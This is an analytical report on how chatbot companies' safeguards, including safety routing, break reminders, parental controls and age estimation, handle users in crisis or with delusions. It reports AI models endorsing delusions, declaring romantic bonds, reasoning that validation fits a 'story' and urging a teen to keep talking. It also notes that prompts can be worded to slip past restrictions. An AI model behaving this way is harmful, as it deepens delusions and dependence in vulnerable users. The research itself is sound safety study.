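Few of the safeguards companies introduced in 2025 changed how a model handles a long chat history. Reversing the GPT-4o update replaced the model but left users' existing chats in place. Crisis-line referrals offer outside help but don't correct the chat. A different model that takes over a sensitive conversation may still receive the same history. Users can continue the same chat after a break reminder. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors prevented long conversations, but only for the users it covered.

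The October retraining of GPT-5 is the clearest exception, since OpenAI tested whether the model's safety held up as conversations grew.

### What single-message tests miss

Tests on single messages can make a model look much safer than it is in conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 56% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The two tests used different situations, so drift may explain only part of the gap.

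A single message may also contain too little evidence of danger. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The simulated user progressed from mildly odd experiences to psychotic ideas. GPT-4o did not treat the situation as a mental-health problem until day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

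GPT-5.1 Instant began to do so on day 7 but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. Because the user's messages became more alarming over time, these results mostly show slow recognition and weak responses rather than drift. A test for drift would also send the later messages in new chats and compare the replies.

The estimates by Mehta and colleagues can show why a single-message test might favour the wrong repair. The table gives the chance that an average chatbot in their sample endorses a delusion with no delusional history in the conversation and after ten delusional replies in a row. It assumes that the estimated influences are causal and that the user's messages add no further influence.

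| Version | No delusional history | After ten delusional replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 77% |
| Starting odds halved | 4% | 62% |
| Chatbot's influence on itself halved | 7% | 33% |

Halving the chatbot's starting odds of endorsing a delusion would look like a large improvement on a single-message test, but the chatbot would still usually endorse the delusion once it had a history of doing so. Halving the influence of its earlier replies on its later ones would cut the endorsement rate in those later replies by more than half, though the single-message test would show no improvement.

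## Routing sensitive conversations to reasoning models

A company can send sensitive messages to a different model instead of making the first one steadier. OpenAI announced such a plan on 2 September 2025 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The plan rests on the assumption that the default model answers badly because it does not deliberate over its safety instructions, and that a model that does should follow them better under pressure.

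### How the router worked

A router is software that picks which model answers. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 in August 2025, mainly to send easy questions to a fast chat model and hard ones to a reasoning model. Safety routing reused this system to send sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. A router based only on difficulty might leave the unemployed man's message about his family with the fast model, because the message is not hard in the way a proof is. Safety routing also overrode the user's choice of model, so someone who had picked GPT-4o could get a reply from another one.

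By late September, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router decided whether to switch models for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). Switches were temporary, so the next message could go back to the original model. ChatGPT did not announce a switch, but it would name the active model if asked.

The trigger seems to have been broader than the announcement suggested. OpenAI's example was acute distress, while Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics". Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* notes that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called lex-au tested prompts to find out. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the tests showed that even harmless emotional or personal prompts often went to a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety,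 as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness.

These were one user's tests, and lex-au could only guess why a particular prompt caused a switch. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable, because many chatbot-related delusions involve the belief that the chatbot is sentient, and a question about its awareness can be an early warning sign.

The label gpt-5-chat-safety suggests that the replacement was sometimes a chat model. Turley also allowed for this, saying the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 designed for such conversations. On 3 October, a month after announcing reasoning models as the destination, OpenAI stopped relying on reasoning for this purpose. Sensitive messages to non-reasoning models would instead go to a retrained GPT-5 Instant, which the company wrote in its *Model Release Notes* now performed "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking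 on these messages and answered faster.

### What remains of it in late 2026

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* presented this as a way to give them more choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that the change also ended the routing of distressed users, and that OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better safety scores. The router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers.

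It is unclear whether safety routing still runs for those subscribers. OpenAI's model release notes contain no further entry about it between October 2025 and August 2026. In a 2026 help page, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes automatic switching only as a response to complex tasks and says users can turn it off. GPT-4o, which many of the rerouted users had chosen, left ChatGPT in February 2026.

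The choice between two models has since largely disappeared. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that from August, Plus and Pro users had one model for quick and slow answers, with a slider for reasoning effort. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released in October, likewise run at settings from Instant to Extra High. A router could still raise the effort for a sensitive message, but OpenAI did not say in either announcement that it does.

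According to *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI now runs its mental-health tests at the lowest reasoning setting because the vast majority of use happens there. This reverses the assumption behind the router, since that setting now has to be safe without handing sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Evaluations of ChatGPT today should therefore start with how it performs at that setting.

### Why OpenAI expected reasoning to help

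OpenAI trains its reasoning models with a method it calls deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of its safety rules and practises working out how they apply before it answers. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models follow safety rules more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts, which are messages written to get around the rules.

This might help the woman with the number plates. A fast model may continue in the excited tone of the chat. A reasoning model could first note that she has stopped sleeping and that its rules prohibit affirming such beliefs before replying. On this view, the default model has learned the right response but fails to apply it, which is a narrow form of missed recognition.

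But resisting adversarial prompts is a different skill from answering someone with a delusion. The woman is sincere and may never ask for anything against the rules. Deliberation also helps only if the rules cover the case, and OpenAI did not extend the self-harm section of its published rules to delusions and mania until 27 October 2025, eight weeks after it announced the router. OpenAI described the additions as longstanding goals, so its internal training material may have covered them earlier.

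### Does more reasoning reduce validation failures?

Moore and colleagues tested this by replaying real chats to GPT-5.4 at its default setting and at high reasoning effort. The rate of delusion-related behaviour, a group of four behaviours that includes endorsing a delusion, was 2.6 percentage points lower at high effort (95% interval −5.5 to 0.4). The rate of relationship-related behaviour, such as declaring a romantic bond with the user, was 2.3 points lower (−4.3 to 0.0). These changes, and those in sycophancy and harm, were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

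The default rates were 15.6% for delusion-related behaviour and 11.1% for relationship-related behaviour. The first interval is therefore compatible with anything from a cut of about a third to a slight increase. The results rule out a dramatic benefit but not a useful one. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in only 1.2% of the relevant replies at its default setting, so extra reasoning could hardly reduce that rate further.

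Results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, were similarly small and mixed. Because Qwen's reasoning is visible, the researchers could read how it arrived at harmful replies. It often classified the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay, and concluded that its reply complied with the safety rules. In one chat about AI sentience, its reasoning was that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. Reasoning can thus produce a justification for validating the user, which is most dangerous when users present real plans as fiction, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did.

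The comparison tests reasoning effort within one model, whereas the router replaced one model with another that had different training. Someone moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Thinking got a newer model as well as more reasoning, and could benefit from the newer model even if the extra reasoning did nothing. The replays also had no detector, so every message reached the model under test, but the router could help only with messages it flagged.

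OpenAI's own scores compare the router's options more directly. When OpenAI announced the plan, reasoning had a clear advantage. GPT-5 Thinking scored 46.6% on mental health and the August Instant model scored 25.1%, so routing every mental-health message to Thinking would have cut failures by 29%. After retraining raised Instant's score to 94.4%, routing those messages to Thinking would have produced more than nine times as many failures as leaving them with Instant, so "just as well" understates the retrained model's performance on this test.

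The scores OpenAI published with GPT-5.2 for the next two generations show that the better choice depends on the kind of danger. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 88.3% | 68.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 96.3% |

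Routing self-harm messages from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.2 Thinking would have cut the failure rate from 6.2% to 3.7%. The same change for messages about psychosis or mania would have raised the rate from 0.5% to 8.5%. Routing all sensitive conversations to Thinking would therefore have helped some users and harmed others. The two models also differ in training, so we can use these scores to choose a model but not to isolate the effect of reasoning.

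The best evidence for deliberation comes from Aquilina and colleagues, who found that open models did better when made to check for a delusion and draft guidance before replying. Rating distress had done little for delusional users, so what a model deliberates about may matter more than how long it deliberates.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that outside researchers have no way to test the router automatically at scale. The study instead tested 14 scenarios by copying a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand, then running the same scenarios through the API, the connection that developers use. GPT-4o referred the user to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API, and its negative behaviour was about half as intense.

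Such a gap could come from a router that passed the most alarming messages sent to GPT-4o to a safer model, or from a different system prompt. The timing fits a router poorly. GPT-4o's referrals in ChatGPT peaked at the fourth of 20 turns and then declined, whereas a router triggered by distress should activate more often as a conversation escalates.

### Missed messages and inherited chats

A router does nothing for messages that its detector misses. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o endorsed the user's delusion in 36.7% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. If a router used GPT-4o by default and sent 30% of messages that express a delusion to GPT-5.4, the overall rate would fall only to 26%. If the detector caught 60% of those messages, the rate would fall to 15%. If it still caught only 30% but sent them to a model that never endorsed a delusion, the rate would remain about 26%.

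Gradual build-up is especially hard to detect. In the simulated month that Sterna and colleagues tested, a detector as slow as GPT-4o would have left the user with the default model for three weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that signs of danger can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary ones. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes its safety summaries, so some of the reasoning is now used to detect danger before the chatbot replies.

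Switching the rest of the conversation to a reasoning model, instead of just one message, would make detection easier because the router would need to catch only one sensitive message. If it had an independent 30% chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one of five 83% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since a router that misses one message tends to miss others in the same conversation. A false alarm would also affect the rest of the chat.

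When the router switches models, the replacement continues a conversation that contains everything the default model wrote. DelusionEval, the replay test by Moore and colleagues, happens to imitate this handover well. Moore and colleagues list as a limitation that a model might never have reached the same point in a conversation of its own, but a replacement model normally takes over a conversation it didn't start. GPT-5.4's low rate of endorsing delusions shows that a well-trained replacement can overcome a short history of validation, though GPT-5.4 did worse with a longer one.

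The default model may then answer the next message, with its old replies still in the context. Mehta and colleagues estimate that one reply that does not endorse the delusion reduces the accumulated influence of earlier delusional replies by only about a quarter, so a single good answer is unlikely to change the course of a long chat.

### Complaints about unannounced switching

A handover can also be jarring. Suppose the default model has spent a week helping the woman decode number plates. She writes that she is frightened, and the reasoning model tells her it sees no sign of a code. When she calms down and asks which plate to study next, the default model resumes decoding, so she sees one companion contradict itself twice in three messages.

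Many users noticed such changes in September 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying customers' anger at being switched from their preferred model whenever a topic became emotionally or legally sensitive. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user complained that some replies in GPT-4o conversations were labelled GPT-5. The user wrote that the switch changed the tone, depth and intensity of emotional and creative chats, and called it a serious transparency issue.

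OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that it would override users' choice of model, citing acute distress, but users were now seeing switches in ordinary emotional chats. In his reply on 28 September, Turley acknowledged the strong reactions and described the system as a test. He compared it to sending harder questions to a reasoning model and said it aimed to give answers in line with OpenAI's published rules.

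That comparison only partly answers the complaint, because extra reasoning on a maths problem still helps with the problem the user posed, whereas a user in distress may feel that someone has taken away the listener they chose. Many of the users who complained were attached to GPT-4o, so any replacement would have seemed cold to them.

The complaints don't show that routing failed. They came from people who chose to post, and a safeguard that stops a chatbot from validating everything will annoy some users even when it works. The complaints also don't show what people in real danger did after a switch, which matters more. Some may have accepted the referral, and others may have reworded their message until the old model answered.

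Switching models secretly could be particularly harmful to someone with paranoid beliefs, who might take the hidden change as proof of a plot. A visible notice would avoid that but would also tell users that a system had judged them to be at risk, perhaps wrongly. Retraining the default model avoids the problem for its users, because the same model answers before, during and after a crisis.

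## Break reminders and time limits

A break reminder suggests that the user stop for a while, but it doesn't change the chatbot's replies, which retraining and routing are meant to improve. OpenAI introduced such reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, a month before it announced safety routing.

Break reminders and time limits are meant to address failures caused by excessive or unnoticed time in conversation. This cause overlaps with two of the six causes but isn't one of them. Long sessions add messages to the context, which matters if drift is the problem, and they take up time that an isolated user might have spent with other people.

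### Reminders and limits in use

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up with the heading "Just checking in" and the question "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which refers to stopping. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* reports that users have to select "Keep chatting" to continue, so one click dismisses the reminder.

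OpenAI said the pop-up would appear during "long sessions" and that the company would keep adjusting the timing. It did not say how long a session had to be, how many people took a break, or whether a break improved the conversation that followed. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* compares the reminders with those on streaming services and social networks, and doubts their effectiveness without data.

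In July 2026, Anthropic took a broader approach with a dashboard for Claude that shows people how their use changes over time, reminds them to log off and lets them decide in advance what they want from a session (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic's Reflection Beta Tracks Your Claude Habits*). A record of use over weeks could reveal a habit of many short chats, which a reminder based on session length would miss. The same month, OpenAI included break reminders in an expansion of its safety features for teenagers (Priyadarshini, 2026, *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*).

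A daily time limit goes further by locking the user out after a set time. Character.AI briefly used a two-hour limit for minors in 2025. A limit doesn't depend on the user's judgement, which is an advantage if a delusion has impaired it. But a limit based only on time applies regardless of what the user is writing, so it could cut off the unemployed man just after he first mentions suicide, unless the company makes an exception for crises.

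A company's limit also covers only its own product. To stop people from using AI assistants for two weeks, researchers at Stanford and two other universities blocked 36 web addresses.

### What a break could change

A break could interrupt rising emotion, give the user time with other people, or clear the chatbot's context. A safeguard might do one of these without the others.

The most plausible immediate benefit of break reminders is that they interrupt emotion. If the woman with the number plates stops at midnight and sleeps, she may be less frightened in the morning. But she is staying up because she thinks the messages are urgent, so she has a strong reason to click "Keep chatting".

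Whether a break brings a user into contact with other people depends on who is available. A user who has dinner with a sister may hear a different view of the number plates, but one who lives alone may spend the break thinking about them.

A break does not clear the context if the user returns to the same chat. In one version of the stress-management chatbot studied in *MEM-STRESS* (2026), each request to the model includes the 12 most recent messages and a summary of the user's earlier chats, so time away does not remove either.

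The drift estimates by Mehta and colleagues suggest the same problem, because influence in their model fades with turns of conversation, not hours. Five replies that do not endorse the delusion would reduce the influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional replies to about a quarter, but an eight-hour break would leave that influence unchanged. This is an inference from how the model measures time, and it concerns only the chatbot's side. A user who has slept or talked to a friend may write something different on returning, which could improve the next reply.

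A reminder during a long session may also come too late. In the same model, the chatbot's influence on itself reaches about 94% of its maximum after ten delusional replies in a row, which would take ten minutes at one exchange a minute. However, Moore and colleagues found that some behaviour kept worsening over hundreds of messages, so a later interruption could still prevent some harm.

A reminder that opened a new chat would act on drift more directly, though it would share the drawbacks of any fresh start.

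The case of Allan Brooks suggests that delusions can persist through many breaks. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands, and encouraged such beliefs for nearly a month. He must have spent many hours away from the screen that month. This happened in May 2025, before the reminders existed, so the case can't show whether a prompt to stop would have helped.

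### Does more time with a chatbot cause harm?

The trial most often linked to this question is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

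People who spent more time each day with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the trial (regression coefficient 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05), after adjustment for their starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04).

These results do not show that time caused the harm, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants choose how long to chat. Someone having a bad month might both chat more and feel lonelier. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

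The results are also hard to apply to break reminders because participants used the chatbot so briefly. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65, so few of their sessions can have been as long as the ones that worry OpenAI.

Short sessions can still foster attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,028 UK adults were assigned to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Compared with versions that avoided relationships, the relationship-seeking versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

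Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would show this pattern. A reminder that appears only in long sessions would not reach someone who becomes dependent through ten-minute sessions.

The best evidence on stopping AI use comes from the Stanford-led trial that blocked AI assistants, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. That group also reported more in-person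 contact. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Some participants turned to people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes, which supports the idea that time away can increase human contact. But the participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and they stayed away for two weeks. Their emotional state did not improve significantly, so the trial gives little reason to think a short break will calm someone in distress. A quarter of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, although a reanalysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

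The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day people had previously used AI. If this holds for people at risk, a safeguard that times each session may be measuring the wrong thing.

Users of companion chatbots may differ. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing. The study was observational, and low wellbeing could also lead people to withdraw and chat more.

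A chatbot's behavior can also increase the time people spend on it. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a relational persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. A company that gives its chatbot such a persona and then adds a break reminder is trying to limit use that its own design helped increase.

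### Do reminders change behaviour?

There seems to be no published trial of break reminders in a chatbot. The nearest evidence comes from studying *friction*, which is effort or delay deliberately added to a product. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's reply again every 15 seconds, and another required prompts of at least 20 words. All six made the tasks longer and more laborious, and people adapted how they worked. The researchers wanted users to think more, not to leave, so the results provide little evidence about whether a pop-up would end a distressing conversation.

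Chen and Gero also review earlier work on social media, where goal reminders, time limits and lockouts have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but often annoyed and frustrated users. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of endless scrolling through short videos, raises the concern that results may also fade as people get used to an interruption. The researchers kept cases in which people quickly started scrolling again because these might show that the intervention had failed.

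A reminder can make people more aware of their habits without changing those habits. Niagara Launcher's *Usage Breaker Results* describes a survey about a feature that interrupts phone use. About 75% of respondents gave it at least 3 out of 6 for making them more conscious of their habits, but the median perceived change in unwanted app use was zero. The feature's developer collected these self-reports without a comparison group, though it had little reason to understate the feature's success.

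This evidence applies best to people who lose track of time while chatting idly, and poorly to someone with a delusion. Scrolling is often a habit that people don't value much on reflection, whereas the woman with the number plates believes she is doing vital work. A user may also feel a duty to the chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes accounts from a study of teenagers' use of companion chatbots in which some people felt guilty about leaving.

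Many heavy users already know they are chatting too much. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by someone who talked to chatbots until the early morning before work. The user had long wanted to stop but kept putting it off, and eventually removed the apps and cancelled a subscription. Reminding this person that they had been chatting for a while would not have told them anything new.

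Research on video games is another reason not to judge harm by hours alone. Fang and colleagues cite work in which intensely involved online players had better psychological and social outcomes than lonely people who played more casually.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Some reminders tell users that they are talking to a machine, and laws in New York and California now require them for certain chatbots. Supporters of these reminders worry that people forget this. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) argued that people naturally infer that anything that can talk is human, and that people with mental illness are at greater risk of manipulation.

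Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument that people who become attached to chatbots generally do so knowing the chatbots aren't human. They may confide more because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. Reminding an isolated person that their one source of comfort isn't human could make them feel more alone. The researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

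One user's experience fits the first part of this argument. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot. The user grieved when an update made the chatbot more distant, despite recognising that it wasn't human.

Someone can know that a chatbot isn't human and still think it is conscious or loves them. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with relationship-seeking chatbots, compared with relationship-avoiding ones, raised belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points out of 100. Most participants still did not believe that AI was conscious, but the shift suggests that conversation can weaken a user's understanding of what they are talking to, which a reminder might counter.

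Neither side has a trial showing what the reminders do. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue persuasively that a bare notice won't prevent attachment in people who already know the facts, but their evidence for serious harm is indirect. They accept that reminders may help in some contexts and want research on when to show or pause them. In *Ask the expert*, Higley (2026) quotes Campos-Castillo calling for wording and timing that protect vulnerable users without taking away the benefits some people get.

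Until such research exists, a company has good reason not to show a stock notice in the middle of a crisis. If the unemployed man writes that nobody would miss him, "Remember, I'm not a person" could sound like agreement that he has no one. A reply that helps him reach someone would be safer. A notice also can't do much if the chatbot then claims to have feelings in its next message, so the company should correct that claim.

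### Which causes a reminder can reach

A break reminder can directly help users who lose track of time, if they would want to stop once they noticed. It can reduce isolation only if the user spends the break with someone. It can limit drift by shortening the chat, but the drift can resume if the user returns to the same thread.

Break reminders and time limits do not change the model's approval training, its comforting style or its failure to recognise danger, which can produce a validation failure in the first minute, before any reminder appears. They also leave the company with an incentive to keep users engaged. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether users get what they came for, but it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A user who takes every suggested break but returns each morning to the same delusion would count as a success on that measure.

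## Parental controls and age estimation

Break reminders leave the decision to stop to the user, while parental controls give part of it to an adult if the user is 13 to 17. OpenAI launched parental controls in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In January 2026 it added age estimation, software that identifies accounts that probably belong to minors.

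These safeguards presuppose two causes of failure: minors are more vulnerable than adults to a bad reply, and no adult knows what they are discussing. Both are forms of isolation and prior vulnerability. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) addresses the first cause, pointing to known differences in teenagers' risk perception, impulse control and emotional regulation. The Raines allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from them while OpenAI's software was flagging his messages, which fits the second.

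### Linking accounts

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and either can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI notifies the parent, who then no longer receives alerts or controls the settings.

The table shows the main settings in late 2026, using the defaults in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Only the parent can change these settings while the accounts are linked.

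| Setting | Default | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | On | Graphic content, viral challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, extreme beauty ideals |
| Saved memories | On, except in some regions | Beliefs carried from one chat into the next |
| Voice mode | On | Attachment to a human-sounding voice |
| Quiet hours | Off | Use at night or at other times the parent chooses |
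| Safety alerts | On | A parent's ignorance of a crisis |

The two settings most relevant to drift have no effect until a parent changes them. Even then, the same chat is still available when quiet hours end. OpenAI also warns that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations, so a chat that has run for months, probably the one that worries a parent most, could continue as before.

### What a parent learns

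At launch, software looked for signs that a teenager might be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained staff reviewed what it found. If they saw acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and phone notification. It accepted that some alerts would be false alarms. In July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to accounts it bans for violent activity, and in August it added alerts about eating disorders.

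Delusions are not on the list. If the woman with the number plates were 15 and had stopped sleeping to decode them, her parents would probably not be alerted unless she also wrote about self-harm, disordered eating or violence.

An alert briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of support, but it never includes the conversation. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* reported at launch that parents could ask for more details, such as when the conversations took place. Adults can choose a trusted contact through a separate feature.

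### How OpenAI estimates age

The controls help only if ChatGPT identifies the user as a minor, and a teenager can enter a false date of birth. OpenAI's age-prediction model therefore also uses the account's age, the times of day its owner is active and changes in use over time, along with the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists general topics of conversation as another signal. When the age estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage settings.

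OpenAI began rolling out age estimation on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later. Since 18 August, it has automatically placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age from 13 to 17.

Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can appeal through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate and stops predicting that user's age.

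The opposite mistake is harder for a family to fix. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it ends the link and the alerts. Parents can't correct this themselves, because only the teenager can verify the account's age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

The only public error rate came from the press. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-estimation system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would be 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

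There seems to be no published rate for adults classed as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some cases. Even a low rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT had 100 million users who were minors and 800 million who were adults, and the system misjudged 12% of the minors and a made-up 5% of the adults, it would put 88 million minors and 40 million adults on teenage settings. Almost a third of the people on those settings would be adults.

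### Does the teenage version behave differently?

Linking an account or estimating an age doesn't change which replies earned a high reward in training or how the model handles a long chat. After the controls were introduced, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that ChatGPT still "becomes less safe during extended conversations".

The exception is the separate policy for under-18s. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. This could counter some of the model's learned supportive style. The rule against implying consciousness is also relevant to a common delusion, since belief in AI consciousness appeared in 46% of the reports in which Morrin and colleagues found delusions. But the Youth AI Safety Institute,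 part of Common Sense Media, describes ChatGPT for Teens as a set of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model. Such instructions can limit the behavior that training produces without removing its cause.

The Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts after the launch. Fowler (2026) reports the results for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. In the second test, ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, it named a hotline in 23% of replies, down from 33%. Referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%.

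Replies about friendship did not improve either. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

The Institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but OpenAI also added new models to ChatGPT that August. One of them scored lower on self-harm than its predecessor, so the fall in referrals could come from the new models, the teenage settings or both. The comparison does show that the teenage version didn't give better crisis referrals overall.

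### Tests of the alerts

Fowler reports that the Institute received no alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts. In one test, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes. Another test ran for 30 minutes and included a stated intention to plan her death, and some lasted an hour. In its wider testing, the Institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

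It concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. Four alerts are weak evidence for this, and the older accounts may have differed in other ways. If the conclusion is right, the alerts will tend to miss a teenager who turns to ChatGPT for the first time during a crisis.

OpenAI, which disputes the findings, disclosed after the tests that alerts can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account, which could explain some of the missing alerts. Fowler replies that the testers saw failures well after that period.

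The results are still hard to reconcile with a reliable system. If each of the 13 accounts had an independent 20% chance of producing an alert, the chance of no alerts at all would be only about 5%. The earlier invented example assumed a higher rate, with 56% of dangerous conversations passing both detection and review. However, any accounts that the testers used before the alerts became active should not count towards the 13.

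Alerts that do arrive may come late. Movieguide, a film-review site for families, reports delays of up to 24 hours. That is weak evidence of the typical delay, but human review must take some time. OpenAI also says the alerts are not real-time monitoring.

### Ways around the controls

A teenager can avoid the controls without technical skill. Consumer Reports lists workarounds such as opening a second account with another email address, using ChatGPT without logging in, and wording a prompt to get past the restrictions. A parent receives a notice when a teenager unlinks an account, but not when the teenager stops using the linked account.

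The Institute also tested age estimation, which is meant to catch such accounts. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework from accounts registered to adults. The accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after the testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged it.

These accounts can't establish an error rate for real teenagers, whose months of use and hours of activity may reveal more about their age than a week of scripted prompts. But the system that chooses the settings did not act on the user's age, even though the chatbot had read it in the conversation.

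An earlier test by the Family Online Safety Institute, which used a simulated teenager's account, also found problems with age checks, delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content (Zhu, *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*). TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* dates the test to November 2025, before ChatGPT had age estimation or a teenage version, so it is weak evidence about the current product.

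### Who uses them

OpenAI does not seem to have published how many families have linked accounts, and uptake of other companies' tools varies too widely to base an estimate on. ChatGPT's controls require more of families than many others do, because the parent needs a ChatGPT account and the teenager has to agree.

The teenagers who accept the invitation may be the ones who least need an alert, because a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from a parent has an obvious reason to decline. The earlier calculation of reach is accurate only if enrolled users are as likely to be in danger as everyone else, so the true reach could be lower than enrolment suggests.

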